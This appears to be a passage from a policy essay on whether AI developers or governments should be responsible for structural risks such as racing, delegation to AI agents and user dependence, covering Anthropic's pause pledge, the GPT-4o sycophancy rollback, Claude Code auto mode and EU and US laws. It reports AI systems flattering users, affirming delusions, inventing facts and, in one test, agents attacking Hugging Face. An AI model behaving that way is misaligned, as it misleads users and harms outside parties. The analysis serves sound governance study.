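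The main weakness of the collective-action argument is that states compete too. If A and B are countries, no higher authority can fine them. Askell and colleagues add that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so national rules might lead governments to compete for them by regulating less. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. None of this makes companies better placed than states to end the race. The weakness also matters less for delegation at home, since a state that keeps human reviewers in its benefits offices gives up little to a foreign rival.

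### Tools

Many possible remedies need powers that only states have. A legislature can tax AI profits, pay for reviewers, give workers a right to consultation, or stop one supplier from dominating a market. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists some of Amodei's economic proposals from June 2026, including better data on AI job losses, wage insurance (which makes up part of the difference when somebody takes a worse-paid job), tax incentives for retaining workers, and possibly a universal basic income. A company could fund a pilot of some of these, but it couldn't tax its competitors to pay for a national scheme.

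Competition law strengthens the case because it limits how companies can cooperate. Rivals that agreed to slow down might be breaking the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an October 2026 briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that such a deal could look like an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing protection for joint research would cover the deal only in part, so the firm considers government engagement and possibly new legislation important. The most ambitious form of the cooperation that Askell and colleagues hoped for may therefore need government permission, even if companies would cooperate without the threat of fines.

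But some of the state's tools are poorly suited to structural risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants to keep American liability law in force alongside any new regulation, with courts dividing responsibility according to fault. That may work for a careless release of a dangerous model, but it would do little for the woman at the benefits agency. Askell and colleagues noted in 2019 that harms such as declining trust in online sources may be too diffuse to attribute to any one company. Wage insurance and a basic income compensate people for losing work, but they would not put anybody back in a position to check the assistant.

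To write a law that did protect human review, the state would need facts it doesn't have, such as how many decisions assistants make on their own and how often reviewers overrule them. Deployers hold some of these facts and developers hold others. The tools argument shows that only governments can apply certain remedies, but developers would still have to help identify and measure the problem.

### Specialisation

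Alignment research needs close access to the most capable models and people who understand how developers train them, and both are scarce outside the companies. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If so, alignment researchers give up valuable work when they spend time on labour markets. Economists and civil servants already study employment and public administration, and they can do it without access to a model's inner workings. Alignment also comes first because a country that manages its dependence on AI very well is still in trouble if the AI is misaligned.

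As with Google DeepMind's plan, this may excuse the alignment team but not the rest of the company. Askell and colleagues counted research into possible social impacts as an ordinary cost of responsible development, and expected companies to evaluate those impacts before release. Lack of money is unlikely to stop the largest developers from doing this work. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, according to *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an article in The American Conservative that is hostile to the company. If the figure is right, Anthropic could presumably afford to hire a few people to study how its customers come to depend on its products.

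Specialisation also creates a problem for governments. Askell and colleagues argued that regulating AI takes a detailed understanding of the technology, and that even people with that understanding may find it very hard to measure a system's social impact. If governments can't develop this expertise, giving them the whole task would only move it to people less able to do it.

### Anthropic's dropped pause pledge

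In 2026 the companies themselves began to use these arguments, especially the second. Anthropic (2023) promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published that September, to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026.

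*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes a collective-action problem as the company's main justification. Catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, and Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down. In the payoff example, Anthropic would be the developer that limits alone and earns 0.

The promise had been weaker than many people thought. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always let the company revise key commitments if other developers weren't following similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had basically given up on hard commitments and would now decide for itself whether the benefits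 of a release exceeded the risks.

According to Mowshowitz, the policy helped get OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and the idea later entered state laws in California and New York. Rivals copied the publishing of a framework, which requires little sacrifice, but even Anthropic dropped the promise to stop, which could make a company lose its position. This fits the collective-action argument well, although one company's decision is weak evidence and a company also has an interest in blaming its competitors.

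### The calls for pacing

In late July, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow AI development deliberately. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that senior executives were among them. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. But Mowshowitz quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that the signatories made up only 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and its DeepMind unit.

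Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, AI's growing role in building its successors, and about a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, during a test. OpenAI had called for binding national rules on 9 September. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* describes this as a reversal, since OpenAI now supported Californian bills that it had partly lobbied against. Amodei published proposals for legislation on 30 November.

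The table separates what each call asked of governments from what the companies committed to do alone. The entries on OpenAI's requests are based on The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* and Stanciuc's (2026) *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. The entries on the November proposals are based on Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* and on Freedom Bunker.

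| Call | Requests to governments | Promises by the companies alone |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | US support for an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development | No slowdown. OpenAI hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. |
| OpenAI, September | Mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting, with evaluations that a model must pass before deployment | None in place of the rules. Days later OpenAI agreed to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators. |
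| Amodei, September | A requirement that other developers accept embedded evaluators, support for coordination between companies, and talks with authoritarian states | Outside evaluators inside Anthropic, with access like an employee's |
| Amodei, November | Risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, power to block unsafe models, safety thresholds, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build its successors | A 14-day wait of the same kind, a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, and a hold on general release of new frontier models until Anthropic gets better at flagging misuse |

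These requests resemble the fine in the payoff example, and embedded evaluators would provide the observation the fine requires. Amodei considers regulating all American frontier companies the most effective method because it covers those that won't cooperate voluntarily. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as wanting companies to set standards together in the meantime, since laws take time. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the whole plan, and that Musk's entire reply was "Dario is right."

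The November delay doesn't fit the payoff example, in which a developer never limits alone. Anthropic held back while Google, by Freedom Bunker's count, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Amodei's explanation is what he calls a race to the top, in which good practice wins a company staff and customers until competitors copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies almost always take more interest afterwards. That would raise the payoff for limiting, but the evidence is his own account, and recruits can only reward practices they notice.

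The six-week delay was also modest. Amodei calls it "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the Bulgarian outlet Actualno, in *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control"), reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both kept releasing frontier models during the autumn, including two from Anthropic earlier in November. Together with the dropped pledge, this suggests that a developer can manage a short delay that it controls, but can't keep an open-ended promise to stop.

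The companies' promise to let in evaluators is a better test, because both made it without waiting for a law. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz found in December that the companies were letting evaluators in but not giving them the full access of an employee, partly to protect intellectual property. He also quotes Amodei's view that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

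All of these requests concern the speed of AI development and the catastrophes that might follow from it. They address one structural risk, the competitive race, and the case for government responsibility there is strong. None of the requests in the table would limit how far a benefits agency can delegate its decisions to AI or how dependent on it the agency can become. Amodei does say that pacing would allow time for public deliberation, and his economic proposals from June deal with job losses. But the companies have not asked governments to take responsibility for preventing gradual disempowerment in the way they have asked for help with the race.

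The American Conservative also doubts the developers' requests, arguing that pacing rules would create a cartel because established companies can afford to comply and newcomers can't. OpenAI says its rules should apply only to the handful of companies with the most powerful models and should not restrict open ones, which would answer part of this objection. But OpenAI also helped write the terms. Khan (2026) points out in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that it had published a full federal framework in June, while Washington was still searching for an approach. The magazine objects to METR too, the evaluator Amodei gave as an example. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine traces part of its funding to an organisation co-founded by Karnofsky, who is married to Amodei's sister. Governments could remove that objection by choosing and paying the evaluators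 themselves, if they could find enough skilled people.

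## What developers control: deployment, delegation and dependence

The companies have asked governments for little help with delegation or dependence, but they make decisions about both whenever they ship a product. They choose who gets a model and at what price, whether an AI agent asks before it acts, and how a chatbot talks to lonely users. Because these decisions help cause structural risk, developers can't leave responsibility for it entirely to governments.

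This counterargument depends on whether those decisions change what people do, which is hard to establish. Many of the figures that developers have published come from ordinary use. They can't show an effect of the design, because people who rely heavily on an assistant may differ from other users in ways unrelated to the product. A trial that randomly assigns people different versions of a product can show such an effect.

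### Deployment: price, defaults and release

A default is what people get if they change nothing. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in spring 2025, too many for one default personality to suit them all. CTV News reported that the company passed a billion active users and two million business customers in 2026.

Free access has a lot to do with that scale. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and over 50 million subscribers, so roughly one user in 18 paid. It has also begun to sell advertising, and a pilot reached more than $100 million in annualized revenue in under six weeks. Advertising gives a company a reason to lengthen conversations, since it usually earns more when people stay longer. OpenAI's figures don't show whether advertising has changed how ChatGPT behaves.

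Much can depend on a single launch decision. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. This tendency to please people at the expense of accuracy or their interests is called sycophancy.

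Automated tests before the launch had looked good. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy. It went ahead because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday, staff could see that the model was misbehaving. They changed its standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about a day.

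A regulator would be unlikely to react within four days, so the episode makes developers look better suited to this part of the job. It also shows that design affects the model's behaviour, since the same users got a noticeably different chatbot almost overnight, but OpenAI gave no measure of what those users then did or felt. OpenAI probably noticed the problem so quickly because the change was sudden. It had shipped five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since the previous May, and if each had made the model slightly more ingratiating, the early feedback might never have looked alarming. Restoring an old model also does not reverse the changes an institution has made while adapting to the newer one.

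OpenAI then promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the metrics looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgement. Its Preparedness Framework sets a higher bar, tracking a danger only if OpenAI can measure it. If OpenAI can hold back a model because experts find it too eager to please, the difficulty of measuring other slow harms is a weaker excuse for leaving them out of the framework.

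A developer loses influence when people can use other models. OpenAI had expected to pass a billion users earlier in the year, according to US media cited by CTV News, but faced growing competition. Anyone with the right hardware can also run an open-weight model, where OpenAI's defaults and usage rules don't apply. Still, the company withdrew a version that its test users had liked and has since roughly doubled its audience. Other things drove that growth, so it doesn't prove that restraint had no downside for OpenAI, but restraint evidently didn't stop the company from growing.

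### Delegation: how often an agent asks

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running programs, and somebody has to decide which steps need a person's approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the company's programming agent, Claude Code, by default asked before every file change and every command. Users who found that tedious could skip the checks with a setting whose name includes the word "dangerously". In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which Claude makes the permission decisions and safeguards monitor each action before it runs. Anthropic made auto mode available to all users in July and the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans in August. If the safeguards block three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

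Anthropic's reason was that people approve requests out of habit. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that people approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of habit because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most requests are probably safe. A more informative test used dangerous commands, and human testers caught 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), according to Hyrax, a software vendor that summarised the results. The classifier, a model that screens commands in auto mode, caught 937 (89%). People blocked roughly 17% early in a session but only about 5% after answering 50 or more requests.

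People and the classifier judged the same commands, so this test does compare two designs, although Anthropic sells the one that performed better. The test also casts doubt on requiring a person to approve every refusal, which looked like a sensible remedy for the benefits agency. If attention fades after 50 requests, caseworkers may sign off on refusals with very little review. They may be more careful than programmers, since they know that somebody's home care is at stake. But the agency's reviewers also rarely overturned anything, perhaps because they had stopped checking.

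The classifier misses a smaller share of dangerous commands than people do, but the number that get through also depends on how many commands agents run. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 commands, of which 100 are dangerous. At the rates in the test, people would let about 86 of the dangerous ones through and the classifier about 11. The gain disappears if automatic approval leads people to run about eight times as many commands. This is plausible, since Anthropic recommends auto mode partly because it lets Claude work alone for longer.

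Anthropic could also improve human review by asking people fewer and better questions. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans leave more room for disagreement, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that people still use their judgement when the developer asks about something that deserves it.

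Anthropic has also measured how long Claude Code works before it hands control back to the user. The median was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 over several months, but the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Auto mode didn't exist yet, so it can't explain the increase. Anthropic notes that new users are less likely to give the agent full latitude. This is consistent with people delegating more as they get used to an agent, but the same pattern would appear if cautious users stopped using the tool.

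Later figures show how much people use these agents, but not why. In a report on about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week. It also says the share of projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Among business customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Anthropic presents this as a benefit of the feature, but the teams that adopted it may already have been more productive.

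The deployer usually makes the final choice. According to Hyrax, auto mode remained optional on Anthropic's Enterprise plan and for customers who use Claude through its API or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. A state agency would probably buy through one of these channels and so be unaffected by the new default. Teams at Adobe, Nuro, Gusto and Garner Health were already running auto mode as their standard before Anthropic changed the default.

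A developer can still see things that its customers can't. Anthropic knows how often people approve requests and how quickly their attention fades, at least on its own service. A developer could regularly tell every customer how often the customer's reviewers overrule the assistant and how long they spend on each case. This would leave every decision to the customer, and the benefits agency's managers would have been shown the figures before the legislature cut the review team.

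### Dependence: flattery and companionship

People may come to rely on an assistant because it is useful and because it is pleasant company, and developers influence how pleasant it is through training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of users made the flattery worse, but has no evidence that this happens broadly.

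Anthropic has studied what people approve of when they press those buttons. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) began with 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the company's consumer service. Claude models read the conversations, and the researchers worked from summaries to protect users' privacy. They looked for conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs, or in which someone left a moral judgement or personal decision to the AI. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the person did next.

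Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or supplied invented facts, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. The researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

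The harm was sometimes visible in the conversation. Some people sent a romantic partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, regretted it and came back to write things like "it wasn't me". Signs that somebody had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that somebody had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues regard these rates as lower bounds, since people may never return to report a regret. All the figures are approximate. Claude's ratings fell within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, and a moderate case rated as mild would still be within one level.

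The researchers then applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than average. Approval was well below average when users showed signs of having acted on Claude's script or adopted its moral judgement, often with regret, but above average when they showed signs of having adopted a false belief. A company that trains on user approval therefore can't rely on it to detect harms that users don't notice.

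These patterns are correlations, since people who want validation may both seek it out and rate it highly. Sharma and colleagues also tested part of the design in an experiment. They generated 360 prompts that invite disempowering answers, drew up to 32 responses to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and picked the best one using a preference model, which predicts the responses people will like and guides training. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers. Anthropic's ordinary training signal, which only the developer can change, therefore doesn't seem to push Claude strongly towards or away from such answers.

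The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Because the rise took several months, Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to the new models alone. It may partly reflect changes in who leaves ratings or how openly people write.

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how harm in individual conversations could become structural. They expect that people with AI assistants will probably outcompete people without them before autonomous AI systems outcompete people. If the winners have let the AI's values replace their own, important work may drift away from what humans want. The study can't test this because privacy restrictions limited the researchers to analyzing one conversation at a time. A developer would learn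 far more about dependence by following individuals for years, but those people would be under observation the whole time.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a trial by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of a chatbot for four weeks, which allowed them to test the effects of its design. Some people typed, while others spoke with a neutral or an engaging voice, and their conversations were open-ended, personal or non-personal. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, and detected no significant effect of any assigned version. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse whichever version they had, but this may be because lonely people talk to chatbots more.

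This result counts against the idea that small interface changes drive dependence, though the trial could have missed a modest effect. If it divided people evenly, about 327 used each of the three modes. By the standard formula, comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.8 × √(2/327), or about 0.22 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's initial scores could have made smaller differences detectable, but a smaller effect could still matter across hundreds of millions of users. The trial also varied the voice and the topic, whereas OpenAI's trouble came from how much the model flattered people.

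Concerns about flattery have more support from experiments. Sharma and colleagues cite Cheng and colleagues (2025), who found that people who discussed real conflicts with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the relationship. They also cite two randomised trials of sustained use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, that found no discernible long-term benefit to wellbeing. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment by Li, Folk and colleagues in which daily texting with a random person reduced loneliness but chatting with a highly supportive chatbot did not. That experiment can't show whether a differently designed chatbot would do better.

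In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its future models. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the concern as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that month, so this would be around 1.2 million people. The table shows how OpenAI measured the improvement in an updated GPT-5.

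| How OpenAI measured emotional reliance | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Its own estimate from live conversations | GPT-5 from August | About 80% fewer responses that broke its guidelines |
| Clinicians' ratings on difficult conversations (n = 507) | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired responses |
| Automated grading on more than 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5 from August | 97% of responses met the guidelines, up from 50% |

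OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 system card dates the two versions of the model to 15 August and 3 October, so a large change in behaviour took seven weeks. This is evidence that design can change a model's responses. OpenAI wrote the guidelines, trained the model to follow them and ran the tests, but the clinicians' ratings are consistent with the test results. None of the three measures shows whether users became less attached.

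OpenAI has nonetheless taken on three of an owner's four duties here by identifying a slow harm, estimating its size and trying to reduce it. But the test covers only emotional reliance. None of these tests would detect dependence that comes from lost skill, like the benefits agency's.

Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowering only when people need the skill to see their situation accurately or to act on their values. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS isn't disempowered. Caseworkers' knowledge of the rules would seem to be such a skill. To find out how fast these skills fade, researchers would need to have one group work with an assistant and another without, then take the assistant away and test both. The Colorado trial measured the first group's work only while it had the assistant. Developers control access to their assistants and could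 run this longer trial with a willing agency, much as OpenAI studied loneliness with the MIT Media Lab.

Users may want the behaviour that makes them dependent. In the Claude conversations involving moral judgements, nearly all users had asked for the verdict, and few disputed it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer, and deferring to a good doctor is often sensible. Users can also switch to a rival chatbot, or to a companion app built on an open-weight model, if their preferred one becomes less agreeable. But the low ratings from people who regretted what they had done suggest that some of them wanted the answer only briefly. A developer that trains its models on momentary approval puts what users want in the moment ahead of how they later feel about it, even if it doesn't intend to.

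### Who decides what is good for users

A developer that tries to reduce dependence will eventually overrule someone's judgment. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". It also trains ChatGPT to encourage users who become attached to it to seek human company. More than 170 clinicians helped with this work, but those who rated the same responses agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

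Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI risks disempowering users if it substitutes its own value judgements for theirs, even with good intentions. A company that decides how much attachment is too much for hundreds of millions of people takes a little influence away from each of them, which is a small version of the harm it wants to prevent. The researchers put safety before autonomy for somebody in acute crisis, and few people would object. Overruling a competent adult who enjoys a flattering companion and also has friends is much harder to justify.

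Some interventions restrict users less than others. Publishing measurements removes no choices, and when a developer changes a default, as Anthropic did with auto mode, users can change it back. Rerouting a conversation regardless of what the user selected needs a stronger reason, such as a danger to life. Leaving everything to users isn't neutral either. When OpenAI added users' ratings to its reward signals, it changed how ChatGPT would treat people who didn't know such signals existed. Elected governments have a better claim than developers to set these limits for everyone, and some have begun to do so for companion chatbots.

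## What governments have taken on and what their laws leave out

Governments have begun to regulate companion chatbots, but most of their laws on frontier AI deal with weapons, cyberattacks and systems that escape control. The table shows which harms the main measures cover, who must act and who can enforce them.

| Measure | Harm it covers | Who has to act | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | A wide range, but only four risks always need assessment | Providers of the most capable models | European Commission |
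| California's SB 53 | Mass casualties or very large property losses from a single incident | Frontier developers | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nearly the same as California's | Frontier developers | State attorney general |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Whatever the signatories' own controls address | Six technology companies | Nobody with legal power |
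| China's rules on human-like AI services, July 2026 | Harm from emotional interaction, including dependence | Companies that provide the services | Cyberspace regulators |
| California's companion-chatbot law | Deception, suicide risk and long sessions by minors | Companies that operate the chatbots | Injured users, in court |

### The EU's wide definition and short list

The EU has the widest definition. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the AI Act's definitions, defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the models. A harm can meet this definition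 without being sudden or intended.

The word "specific" is the main difficulty in applying the definition to structural risk. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The benefits agency could lose its skilled staff just as easily by using a two-year-old model that reads case files well enough, so a provider could argue that this kind of dependence has little to do with frontier capabilities. Gradual disempowerment is more plausibly specific to high-impact capabilities, because it supposes AI that can do most of the work people do now.

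Article 55 of the Act requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Providers can show that they comply by following the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), which is voluntary, although those that don't sign it still have to obey the Act. Signatories promise to identify the systemic risks from each model, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable, and reduce those that aren't. They also promise to define who in the company is responsible for managing these risks. These commitments cover most of what it takes to own a risk, so a company that applied the whole process to dependence would go far beyond its current safety framework.

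But the Code leaves providers much choice about which risks go through the process. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that they must always assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Companies had already put almost the same dangers in their own frameworks. Providers are also expected to look for other risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the four as risks that need particular attention within this broader search.

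For the broader search, the Code gives examples that providers should draw on, including risks to public mental health, economic security and democratic processes, and risks from concentration of power. Several of these are structural or close to it. However, a provider can consider concentration of power and conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind, and then the later steps don't apply.

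The Code's guidance on what makes a risk systemic accommodates slow harms better than OpenAI's five criteria do. It lists six characteristics that count towards the label but aren't required. Gradual disempowerment would plausibly have four of them, since it grows with a model's capabilities and reach, can set off other risks and is hard to reverse. It lacks the other two, speed and the ability of a few actors to cause disproportionate harm. The Code also lists possible sources of risk that no test of a model would reveal, such as the number of users, the level of human oversight and the vulnerability of the social environment.

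Outsiders may never learn how providers use this freedom. Providers send their risk assessments to the AI Office, but publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office can at least see whether a company considered concentration of power and, if the company dismissed that risk, could ask why.

Incident reporting helps less. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to outcomes such as death, serious harm to health or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Signatories must report a death within 10 days of learning that their model was involved, and serious harm to physical or mental health within 15. The case of the woman who lost her home care might qualify if her health suffered badly enough, but the developer would have to hear about it, and the report would cover only one claimant. Over several years, an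 agency loses the ability to check its assistant, so there is no date from which to count 15 days.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models, order changes, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is less certain that it has enough staff to use these powers on unfamiliar risks. In a statement published with the Code in July 2025, and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit. They also complained that nobody had the job of following frontier AI development and considering what it meant for the Office's work. The Office may have hired more people since. That job is particularly important for slow harms, because no incident report will bring them to the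 regulator's attention.

The same experts wanted the Commission to say that these duties cover only risks specific to frontier capabilities. They had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers and feared that hundreds of models would soon pass the Act's computing threshold of 10^25 operations. Their proposal would spare smaller developers a heavy burden, but it would also strengthen the argument for ignoring dependence, which ordinary models can also cause.

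Another part of the Act fits the benefits agency better. It classes as high-risk the AI that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits, and requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An agency that could no longer find such people would break the law. But the EU has postponed these rules until December 2027, and they apply to each deployer separately. Every benefits agency in Europe could keep competent overseers and comply with these rules, even if they all depended on the same two companies for their assistants.

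### American laws and the single incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property losses, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

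This definition excludes nearly all structural harm. When 170,000 people in Rhode Island wrongly lost food aid, nobody had built a weapon or lost control of a machine, so the case would fall outside the definition even if a frontier model had made the decisions. Gradual disempowerment would fall outside too, at least until it ended in a sudden disaster.

Lawmakers had a practical reason to write the definition this way. A court can establish that an attack took place, count the victims and ask whether the model helped. It would struggle to do the same for a decline in caseworkers' skills over ten years and across dozens of agencies. But a law on slow harm could avoid the need to prove who caused it by requiring developers and deployers to measure things such as how often reviewers overrule an assistant, and penalising those that don't report the figures.

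SB 53 already works partly this way for catastrophic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company could voluntarily add dependence to its framework, but it might then face penalties for failing to meet a standard its competitors never adopted. The law therefore gives companies a small incentive to include fewer risks in their frameworks.

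New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will change little for structural risk because lawmakers amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, including the definition based on a single incident. The RAISE Act also sets up an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee frontier developers, which could be useful if lawmakers later widened the definition.

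President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor might find that a company breaks its own rules, but would have no reason to examine dependence unless those rules covered it.

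### Rules for companions and dismissals

A few laws address harm that accumulates. China's rules on "anthropomorphic" AI services, which imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally, took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that regulators published in December 2025 required companies to warn users against excessive use, assess their dependence and intervene when they showed signs of addiction. It also barred companies from designing their services to replace social contact. The draft therefore required providers to identify, measure and reduce a slow harm, which no American law for frontier developers does.

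To judge whether someone is becoming dependent, a company must follow that person over time and draw conclusions about their emotions. Many people would hesitate to let a company do this, especially in a country where the state can easily obtain its records. Anthropic's researchers avoided following people over time for privacy reasons.

California's companion-chatbot law has applied since January 2026 and requires much less. Operators must tell people they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must suggest a break at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Lawmakers dropped the bill's limits on reward techniques that encourage excessive use. The law may therefore provide only a reminder that the companion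 is an AI to an adult who slowly withdraws into conversations with it.

In 2026 California also banned employers from firing people based solely on an AI system's decision. This puts the duty on the deployer, which knows how many decisions it delegates and can change the process. The ban requires a person to take part, but that person may have no influence on the decision. A manager who approves a long list of dismissals every month may catch few mistakes, as people did in Anthropic's test of dangerous commands. Employers could be more accountable if they also had to report how often managers reject the system's recommendations.

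These laws cover a relationship, between an AI companion and its user or an employer and its staff, and make the more powerful side responsible for it. This is a sensible way for a state to deal with part of a structural risk, because the company can act at once and the regulator knows whom to punish. It works much less well against a competitive race or a whole profession's dependence on one supplier, where every company may be treating its own customers properly. Somebody would have to look at the companies' combined effect, and few governments are in a position to do so.

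### What 24 governments have in place

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published by the World Internet Conference in November 2026, gives some idea of what governments can currently do. The conference is a China-based organisation that brings together officials, companies and researchers. The report assesses 24 countries (13 high-income, eight upper-middle-income and three poorer) using laws, official announcements and other public documents up to 31 August 2026.

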